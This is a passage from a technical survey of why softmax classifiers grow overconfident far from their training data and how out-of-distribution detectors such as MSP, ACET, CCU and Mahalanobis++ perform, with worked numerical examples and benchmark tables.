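$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, b_l - b_k}}.$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so all the exponentials shrink to zero and the probability tends to 1.

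Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits in the last region is $0.3\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 5$ the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.622. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 2 and 0.881, and at $\alpha = 30$ they are 8 and 0.9997. Only the input's scale, $\alpha$, has changed. Temperature scaling only raises the $\alpha$ needed to reach a given confidence. With a temperature of 4, the confidence at $\alpha = 30$ falls to 0.881, but it reaches 0.9997 again at $\alpha = 110$.

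The theorem's only condition is that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay fixed. In a two-class problem, for example, a gap of 1 would hold the confidence at 0.731 however far the input moved. The rows could be identical if every hidden unit were off in the last region, which would make all the logits constant. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for normally trained networks and know of no way to make training violate it on purpose. Even when the condition holds, two classes can tie for the largest slope along a few exceptional directions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input rather than every input.

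Softmax alone is not to blame for this behaviour. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute each logit from the distances between the input and the $n$ training examples $x_i$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training examples, every term is close to zero. All the logits are then close to zero too, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

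$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. An RBF network and a ReLU network can share the same softmax, but only the ReLU network's logits keep growing with distance.

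### Tests on trained networks

The theorem doesn't specify the distance at which confidence becomes high, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They took 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values of each by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

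They also tried to prevent the problem with two training methods. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and adds the logarithm of the MSP on them to the loss, so that training lowers the confidence on noise. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) applies the same penalty, but before each training step it alters the noise images to raise the confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

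The table gives the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained the ordinary way and one trained with each method. The "adversarial noise" row uses the same kind of altered noise as ACET, but with a longer search.

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
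| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the classifier was more confident on adversarial noise than on almost any real test image, and the AUROC was 0.035. CEDA lowered confidence on plain noise to one tenth, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but a small change to the noise raised it again. ACET kept confidence low on both plain and altered noise. Neither method noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy.

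Both methods also greatly reduced confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training, but had practically no effect on CIFAR-100 or photographs of classrooms. Hein and colleagues attribute this lack of effect to the similar structure of the images. Training a network to have low confidence on noise seems to help with images that differ fairly obviously from the training photographs, and hardly at all with ordinary photographs of other things.

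ACET networks still use ReLU, so the theorem applies to them too. For CIFAR-10, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and for the digits it rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$. For CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9.

### Images have a limited range

If an image's pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 8.1 usually gives something that isn't a valid image, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore ran another test in which they clipped the enlarged noise to the permitted range, so that any value above 1 became 1. The networks with ordinary training still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset. With ACET, the share was 50.2% for the house-number network, 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, and zero for the other two.

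So a limited range of pixel values does not keep confidence low. But these pictures are strange, and a camera is unlikely to produce one by accident. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 ends up at the maximum of 1. That is about 88% of the values in a noise image, so the picture is mostly white with coloured specks.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that scaling up input values is a poor model of the unfamiliar images that matter in practice. They think low-dimensional diagrams have misled people about this. In a plot with two input features, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point outwards, which raises confidence. Doing the same to an image only makes it brighter, and they question whether a digit with magnified pixel intensity should count as OOD. For them, "far from the training data" means an unfamiliar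 kind of image with ordinary pixel values. In their benchmark tests, overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images accounted for more of the lost AUROC than extrapolation to high confidence did.

This objection seems right for photographs. The theorem is about the scale of the input, so it applies even to a training image whose pixel values have been multiplied by a large number, though its content is familiar. A picture of a shoe differs from the training digits in content, and the theorem can't be used to predict how confident the network will be about it.

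The objection is weaker when inputs have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and the time elapsed. Time can grow without limit, and people who want a forecast will ask about dates beyond the data. The paper reports that predictions already settle into their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years past the observed times.

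### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

A natural response is to compare several predictions for the same input. One can train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by repeating the prediction with different random units switched off each time.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) study how these methods behave far from the data by increasing one feature of the input and holding the rest fixed, as when a single laboratory value goes far outside the usual range. By the same argument as before, the input eventually stays in one region of each network. If that region's matrix $V$ has no zero entries, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity, and further changes in the input stop affecting the softmax output. If the feature also affects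 each class's logit at a different rate, one class's probability goes to 1.

They then prove that four common measures approach fixed values as the feature grows: the MSP, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy (spread) of the averaged probabilities, and the mutual information, the part of that entropy due to disagreement between networks. The result holds for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as well as single networks.

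The proof rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but the fixed level it approaches can be high or low, depending on how much the networks disagree. Suppose an ensemble has five networks, and far out in one direction three give "cat" a probability of 1 and two give "dog" a probability of 1. The average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the mutual information is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, so the ensemble would flag the input. If all five networks gave "cat" a probability of 1 in another direction, every measure would show zero uncertainty, however far the input was from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse networks could in theory detect such inputs, but point to experiments in which such networks often failed to do so reliably.

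Agreement between networks does not protect against a deliberate search either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool three ImageNet networks of different designs at once. After 4,000 generations, the images reached an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights and treats them as exact. A Bayesian method instead keeps a distribution of plausible weights and averages the predictions over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that doing this for only the last layer keeps confidence below 1 far from the data, at least with two classes.

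Let $h$ be the feature vector of an input, and let the last layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The gap between the two logits then has mean $\mu^\top h$ and variance $h^\top \Sigma h$. Averaging over the weights gives a confidence of approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|s|}}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top \Sigma h}}.$$

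When the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$, the numerator and denominator both grow like $\alpha$, so their ratio approaches a finite limit and the confidence stays below 1.

Suppose a model has a single feature whose weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. When the feature equals 1, ordinary training gives a confidence of 0.731 and the Bayesian average gives 0.700. When it equals 10, ordinary training gives 0.99995 and the Bayesian average gives 0.829, which never rises above 0.832 however large the feature becomes. About 84% of the plausible weights are positive and 16% are negative. Far from the data, each weight on its own would give a nearly certain answer, so the average is close to the share of weights that are positive. If the standard deviation were 0.5, nearly all the plausible weights would be positive, and the limit would be 0.96. The method therefore guarantees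 a limit on confidence, but whether that limit is low enough to be useful depends on the spread of the weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the distribution without retraining the network, using a Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread of the weights from how sharply the loss curves around their trained values. With two classes, this leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. They tested a classifier for two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes on noise images whose pixel values they had multiplied by 100. The approximation lowered mean confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 0.995. It also lowered confidence on the familiar images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The test somewhat favoured the method, because they had used ordinary noise images to choose the width of the distribution.

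There is no proof for more than two classes, and the results are mixed. On noise enlarged by a factor of 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence fell only from 100.0% to 99.9%, and the AUROC was 0.096. A version that covers all the layers takes more computation but did much better on the digits, with an AUROC of 0.973. The gains on real images were small. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964.

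### Guaranteed low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, took a different approach, and proved that their classifier's confidence becomes nearly uniform far from the training data, with any number of classes. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), combines the classifier with two models of how common an input is. One estimates the density of familiar inputs, $q_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the other the density of unfamiliar ones, $q_{\text{out}}(x)$. If $p_k(x)$ is the ordinary softmax probability of class $k$, the final probability is

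$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\, q_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This version of the formula assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common overall, as Meinke and Hein did in their experiments. The final probability is close to the original softmax probability where familiar inputs are much denser, and close to $1/K$ where unfamiliar inputs are much denser. For example, suppose the softmax gives 0.9997 with ten classes. The final probability is 0.991 if $q_{\text{in}}$ is a hundred times $q_{\text{out}}$, and 0.109 if $q_{\text{out}}$ is a hundred times $q_{\text{in}}$.

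The guarantee depends on both density models being sums of bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves, with the curves for unfamiliar inputs always wider. Far enough from the data, the wider curves must give a much higher density, whatever the neural network computes. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. More powerful density models would describe images better, but Meinke and Hein avoided them because nobody knew how to control their behaviour far from the data.

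A second result covers every point within a given distance of an input, which no finite set of test images could do. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images for each of five datasets and calculated a region around each image in which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times its minimum, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched those regions for images that other detectors would accept. On CIFAR-10, every search against the plain MSP, an ensemble, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score found an image that scored as more familiar than the median test image. Searches against ACET never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded 3.5% of the time on CIFAR-100. CCU could not fail, because its guarantee covered all of the regions searched. It is more informative that the other detectors did so badly, since most of them separate ordinary noise from photographs well.

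CCU also did well on ordinary unfamiliar images, but little of this is due to its guarantee. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.873 for the MSP. Outlier exposure, which trains on the same large collection of unrelated photographs but has no guarantee, reached 0.953. CCU's guarantee applies only beyond a certain distance from the training data, and a photograph of an unfamiliar animal can easily be closer than that.

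### Other activations and transformers

Many newer networks, including most transformers, use smoother functions than ReLU. A common one is the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. An input of 5 gives almost exactly 5, and an input of −5 gives almost exactly zero, so GELU differs from ReLU mainly near zero. But a GELU network has no finite set of regions with exactly constant slopes, so the proof does not directly apply, and Ulmer and Cinà left the question open. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, and points out that a single unit, which grows on one side and flattens on the other, can be misleading. So replacing ReLU with GELU doesn't seem to stop the logits from growing.

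Layer normalisation, which nearly all transformers use, makes a bigger difference. It subtracts the mean of the $n$ numbers in a layer and divides by their standard deviation, so the resulting vector has length $\sqrt{n}$ however large the original numbers were. If layer normalisation comes just before the logits, they cannot grow without limit, so confidence cannot approach 1 merely because the input is larger. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does not limit the logits in this way, because after training it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single layer normalisation is enough to make a network's extrapolation stable.

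As with ensembles, the fact that confidence settles matters less than the value it settles at, which can still be too close to 1 for the limit to matter in practice. For a layer of 768 numbers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 27.7. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by as much as 27.7, which allows a confidence within a trillionth of 1.

Layer normalisation also affects confidence on familiar data. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that versions of GPT-2, an early language model, became overconfident after it was removed. In the medium-sized model, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The paper links the change to a few "confidence neurons", which affect all the logits about equally. An equal shift in the logits would hardly change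 the softmax probabilities, but these neurons also add a large amount to the values that enter layer normalisation. This increases the number those values are divided by, which shrinks the gaps between logits. Without the normalisation, the neurons had no effect.

The ReLU theorem requires scaling up the input, which isn't possible with text. A language model's input consists of tokens from a fixed list, each with a fixed vector, so a token can't be multiplied by 30. The model can still continue a strange sentence with high confidence, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

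The theorem covers the image classifier ResNet-50 but not the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which use layer normalisation. In Shin and Kim's comparison, the MSP did about equally well on all three, although it should do clearly worse on ResNet-50 if unlimited growth of the logits were its main weakness on real photographs. The networks differ in many other ways, so this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' view that the trouble with ordinary unfamiliar images mostly has other causes.

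## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs: missing familiar features

Pearce and colleagues report that the MSP detects unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and network designs, where guessing would score 0.5, even though softmax has no term for novelty. Methods built to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce and colleagues explain the MSP's performance with two properties of trained networks. The final layer spreads the classes out evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. The earlier layers filter out whatever doesn't help to tell the training classes apart, so unfamiliar images tend to land in that region.

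### Room between the classes

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a class's weights form a vector $w_k$ in the same space as the feature vector $h$. Leaving out the added constant, which is usually small,

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length, or norm, of the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$. An image gets a high logit for "cat" if its features are strong and point in the cat direction.

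Pearce and colleagues proved that, for equally common classes whose average feature vectors have the same fixed length, an even spread of the weight vectors gives the lowest training loss (with a penalty on large weights). The angle $\varphi$ between any two classes then follows from a short calculation. Evenly spread vectors of length 1 add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

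$$0 = K + K(K-1)\cos\varphi, \qquad \cos\varphi = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and ten classes about 96 degrees apart. Real final layers come fairly close to this, but when there are many classes, related ones such as dog breeds point in somewhat similar directions.

The spread matters because the MSP is low only near a boundary between classes. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, a detector flags an unfamiliar image only when its features lie closer to a boundary, roughly, than those of 95% of the training images. When the clusters are tight and evenly spread, most of the space between them is close enough to a boundary for the detector to flag an image there.

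When class directions are unevenly spread, an image can fit its class less well yet get a higher confidence. Suppose three class directions in a plane point up, left and right. A feature vector of length 1 that points right gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it 26 degrees downwards raises the confidence to 0.700, because the vector moves away from "up" faster than from "right". Pearce and colleagues proved that this can't happen with evenly spread directions, at least for two classes, three classes or a very large number.

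They also tested the effect directly by fixing the final-layer weights of a small network in various arrangements and training the rest on three kinds of handwritten digit. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. Every arrangement was about 99.5% accurate, but the AUROC was high only when those weights were evenly spread or the network could learn them freely. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its final layer allows low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

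### What the earlier layers filter out

A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its pattern, and training fits these patterns to the known classes. A picture of a shoe contains few of the loops and strokes that distinguish digits, so most of a digit classifier's filters respond weakly to it. The loops and strokes it does contain rarely occur in the combination that makes a 3 or an 8. The feature vector is then shorter than usual, points somewhere between the class directions, or both, and these changes tend to lower confidence. *T2FNorm* (2023) also attributes the shorter length to missing features, since ReLU outputs zero wherever a learned feature is missing.

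A shorter feature vector lowers the MSP just as a higher temperature does, because it shrinks all the logits (apart from their constant terms) by the same factor. The ReLU theorem describes the opposite case, in which ever larger pixel values produce ever larger features.

Pearce and colleagues looked for the filtering effect across a whole input space. They trained a network on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, a size that allows $2^{81}$ possible images. They then sampled more than 100 million images at random and picked out those with the highest confidence for each digit. These images were noisy, but all had visible traces of the digit, so confidence was highest where something familiar had appeared by chance. In another test, they used digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Adding layers soon stopped improving accuracy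 but kept improving the AUROC. Pearce and colleagues suggest that deeper filters respond to larger parts of an object, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes that, more generally, a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each, the lowest confidence possible. But if 95% of the training images showed healthy tissue, the guess would be 95% "healthy", and a network that reverted to it would give an unfamiliar image high confidence. The pattern therefore helps the MSP detect unfamiliar inputs mainly when the training classes are reasonably balanced.

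### A formula for strength and fit

Pearce and colleagues combine the two properties in one simplified formula. They assume that the class directions are evenly spread and that the features are at the same angle to every class except the predicted one, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. If the weight vectors have length 1, the predicted class leads every other class by $\lVert h\rVert\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the predicted class. Putting this gap into the softmax gives

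$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}.$$

The norm measures how strongly the image activates the learned features, and the cosine measures how well their combination fits a known class.

With ten classes, a familiar image with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 has an exponent of $-10 \times 1.011$, or $-10.11$, and a confidence of 0.9996. An unfamiliar image with a norm of 4 and a cosine of 0.5 has an exponent of $-2.44$ and a confidence of 0.56. Lowering the norm alone would reduce the confidence only to 0.86, and lowering the cosine alone would reduce it only to 0.98.

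These numbers are useful only for ranking images. A real network's weight vectors have a different length, which would change every confidence but not the order. The assumption about the other classes is also slightly inconsistent. When the class directions are evenly spread, the cosines for all the classes add up to zero, so if the largest is 0.5, the other nine average −0.06 rather than −0.11. An exactly even final layer would give the unfamiliar image a confidence of at most 0.51.

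### Where the rest of the AUROC goes

The same account also explains how the MSP can fail. An unfamiliar image might have features that lie further out than those of the training images, where confidence is even higher. The familiar images might be ambiguous, which lowers their scores to the level of the unfamiliar ones. Or the two kinds of image might have the same features, in which case no score computed from the last hidden layer could separate them.

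To measure these causes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They scored each image by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which did slightly better than the MSP, and then by how densely the training images fill the region around its features. The density score flags anything outside the training clusters, even with no boundary nearby, so they attribute its advantage over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguity. They attribute what the density score still misses to overlap between the features.

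| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 0.884 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its own average requires 10.7. The table's caption also blames a different cause, probabilities so close to 1 that they round to the same number, although this cost nothing in these tests.)

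Overlap accounted for more of the loss than the softmax on average, but it was the smaller problem for digits and clothing and by far the larger one for the three sets of colour photographs. The loss attributed to overlap is whatever the density score could not explain, so a better score computed from the same features would attribute some of it to the softmax instead. The 7.4 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss from overlap.

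A particular pair of classes can overlap completely. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. Richer features seem to make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five small datasets, such as pets, flowers or satellite images, reached an average AUROC of 0.990 with the MSP and almost exactly 1 with the density score. That test was easy because images from different datasets, such as pets and satellite photographs, look very different.

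### The Familiarity Hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on the logits work mainly because unfamiliar images lack familiar features, which lowers their scores, and not because the detectors respond to novel features. The paper states this hypothesis for the maximum logit and treats the MSP as a closely related score.

They contrast this with a table of iris flower measurements. Someone who knows only two of its three species would still notice the third, because its petals are far shorter. This is possible because the table lists petal length for every flower, whether or not it helps to separate the two known species. A neural network instead learns its features from the known classes, so it may have no feature for a property that never helped to separate them.

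Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised some kittens among only vertical stripes and others among only horizontal stripes. When someone shook a rod held vertically, a kitten raised with vertical stripes ran to play with it, while one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. When the rod was held horizontally, only the kitten raised with horizontal stripes ran to play with it.

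Several earlier results fit the hypothesis. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that the features of unfamiliar images cluster around a single point, and used distance from that point as a detection score. Dietterich and Guyer saw a similar pattern in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters and left most images of the other four classes in the middle. They also found that an image of a known class had about ten strongly active features (activation above 1), while an image of a novel class had about six.

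#### Blurring the object

When fewer features are active, the missing ones could describe the background rather than the object. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which annotators have outlined every object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. They then copied each photograph and heavily blurred only the object in the copy. Any feature whose activation differed between the two versions must depend at least partly on the object.

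The features for each known class fall into four groups, according to whether they become less or more active when the object is blurred and whether their weight for the class is positive or negative. Features that become less active respond to something in the object. If the hypothesis is right, the low logits of novel images should come mostly from features that respond to the object and have a positive weight, because these normally count in favour of the class.

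A feature's contribution to the logit is its activation multiplied by its weight. Subtracting that contribution from the feature's average contribution for known images shows how much the feature lowered the logit. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to the object and count in favour of the class lowered the logit by 6.23. Features that become active when the object is missing and count against the class lowered it by a further 1.11. The other two groups together accounted for only 0.18.

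Across all 857 novel images, the features that count in favour of the class explained virtually all the variation in the maximum logit. They also explain the detector's mistakes, because they were more active in the novel images it scored as most familiar than in the average known image. For example, an image of a cat might have activated the features for "dog" more strongly than many images of dogs do.

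This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it breaks the score itself into parts. It shows that the drop in the score comes from missing parts of the object rather than from the background or extra features that count against the class. But a sum of weighted features can only include features that the network has, so the experiment could not have revealed a response to something truly new.

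#### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each of them.

*The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance.* The maximum logit gives most weight to the features that matter for each class, while the Mahalanobis distance weights features the same way for all classes and includes many that are irrelevant to the class in question. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four novel classes, the AUROC was 0.883 for the maximum logit, 0.878 for the MSP and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance also came last on the four other tests. On one of them, with six known and four novel ImageNet classes, its AUROC of 0.454 was worse than guessing.

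*Hiding a known object should make it look novel.* On the PASCAL photographs, the AUROC for known against novel objects was 0.671. Blurring the known objects and leaving the novel ones sharp lowered it to 0.540. Chance is 0.5, so the score barely distinguished blurred objects the classifier had learned, such as dogs, from sharp ones it had not, such as buses.

Training on additional classes should help, because more classes should produce more specific features, whose absence is then more informative. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, and scored both by the maximum logit among the ten known classes. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. They also made the features more specialised, with a few active on 2% or fewer of the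 known images, whereas every feature in the network trained on the known classes alone was active on at least 20%.

All three predictions came true, but they don't support the hypothesis equally well. A blurred patch in a sharp photograph is itself new, so a novelty detector would also have flagged it. Adding classes meant training with nine times as many classes, along with all their images, which might improve any detector. The comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is the most specific of the three, but later results have overturned it.

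*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) offers its own results as further support. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect when shrunk to fit than when cropped. The paper argues that shrinking a picture preserves the object's overall structure, and so more of the familiar features. The result agrees with the hypothesis, but almost any theory would predict that images are harder to detect when they look more like the training data.

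The hypothesis may also explain why ensembles and Bayesian methods often improve detection only modestly. If all the networks in an ensemble lack a feature for whatever is new, comparing their predictions won't supply it. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that the networks would have to learn different features, not just different weights for similar ones.

### Hidden objects and crowded pictures

Two kinds of picture show what it means in practice to detect missing familiarity instead of novelty.

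A cat behind a sofa may have only its ears and tail showing. Nothing about the cat is new, and a person would still recognise it. But say the classifier's logit for "cat" is normally 8, with 2 each from the ears, eyes, whiskers and tail. Hiding the eyes and whiskers lowers it to 4, which may well be below the detector's threshold. The detector would then wrongly flag a familiar animal as unfamiliar. The blurring test is an extreme version of this case, and the fall in AUROC to 0.540 suggests that such false alarms could be common.

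If a picture shows a fully visible cat beside an animal the classifier was not trained on, such as an okapi, the cat still supplies all the usual features. The logit for "cat" stays near 8, and the detector accepts the picture despite the okapi. Dietterich and Guyer predict this failure from the hypothesis but do not test it. They recommend locating each object in a picture and scoring it separately, which works only if the locating step also finds objects of unknown kinds.

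The MSP could behave a little differently from the maximum logit here, because it also depends on the runner-up's logit. If the okapi activated enough of the features for "horse" to give that class a logit of 7, the MSP would fall to about 0.73. But an actual horse standing next to the cat would have the same effect, so the lower confidence would reflect two plausible answers and wouldn't indicate that one of the animals was new.

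An attacker could exploit the same weakness to hide a novel object just by raising the logit of any one known class. Dietterich and Guyer expect this to be very easy with existing methods for making small, targeted changes to an image.

### Are the features of unfamiliar images really weaker?

Much of the argument so far assumes that unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes this to the training loss, which increases the length (norm) of training images' feature vectors but not of others. The paper adds that unseen images can still activate the filters, as fooling images do. *DAVIS* (2026) found that familiar images had higher average and maximum activations than unfamiliar ones in most feature dimensions.

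Other networks show the reverse. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that for a range of networks, unfamiliar photographs from the NINCO benchmark often had larger norms than familiar ones from ImageNet. Only artificial images such as noise tended to have small norms. They note that the earlier findings came mostly from simple networks with unusually long training. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, reviewed results in both directions and concluded that there is no consistent pattern. Even within one network, some classes have smaller norms than the unfamiliar images and others have larger ones.

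The norm therefore can't be the whole explanation for modern networks. This is a problem for the simplest version of the account, in which an unfamiliar image activates every feature less. It is less of a problem for the Familiarity Hypothesis, which concerns only the features that count in favour of the predicted class. An image of an okapi could activate many features of horses, zebras and giraffes, and so have a large norm, without activating enough features of any one of these animals.

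### What the Mahalanobis results change

Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 44 ImageNet networks of many designs, using five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for the MSP, 49.0% for the maximum logit, 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, which ignores the norm. On the two near-OOD datasets, the plain distance and the maximum logit were nearly equal, at 62.5% and 62.0%, while Mahalanobis++ reached 52.9%. The prediction that the maximum logit should perform best therefore does not hold in general.

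Their analysis suggests another reason for the very poor Mahalanobis results of 2022. In most of the networks they examined closely, images with small norms got small distances, whether or not they were familiar. For one transformer, they multiplied the features of the NINCO images by a constant. Doubling the features made every unfamiliar image detectable, but halving them, or even setting them all to zero, made the detector accept every one of these images.

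Under this formula, an image with no features at all can count as a typical member of a class. On average, each independent direction in feature space adds 1 to the squared distance between a training image and its own class average. This network has 1,024 features, so an ordinary training image is at a squared distance of about 1,024. The zero vector, which represents an image with no features, can easily be closer to a class average than that.

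So a plain Mahalanobis score can rate an input as more familiar because it lacks features. Such a score would fail on images like Dietterich and Guyer's novel ones, which had fewer active features than the known ones. They attributed its failure to irrelevant features, but the feature norm may have mattered more. Nobody seems to have checked this on their networks.

The success of Mahalanobis++ may count against the hypothesis itself, depending on what the score responds to. Suppose a network has six features. The first four belong to cats, with a weight of 1 for "cat", and the other two belong to other animals, with a weight of 0. The cosine in the table compares each image with the average cat. It is simpler than Mahalanobis++ but also ignores the norm.

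| Image | Features | Logit for "cat" | Norm | Cosine with the average cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 12 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| All cat features weak | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Half the cat features missing | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| All cat features, plus two others | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 7.3 | 0.82 |

The logit for "cat" falls when an image's cat features are weak or missing, but doesn't change when the image also has features that no cat should have. The cosine doesn't change when the cat features are weak, but it falls when they are missing or when the image has these extra features. So a score that ignores the norm can still detect missing features, as well as extra ones.

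Rabinowitz and colleagues base their reply to Dietterich and Guyer on the last row. They argue that small weights help to classify known images, because the features of other animals shouldn't affect the score for "cat", but also discard evidence that an image is not a cat. They illustrate this with one ImageNet class and the unfamiliar images that most resembled it to the network. The average logit was only slightly higher for the real members (8.96) than for the unfamiliar images (8.14), although the unweighted features looked different.

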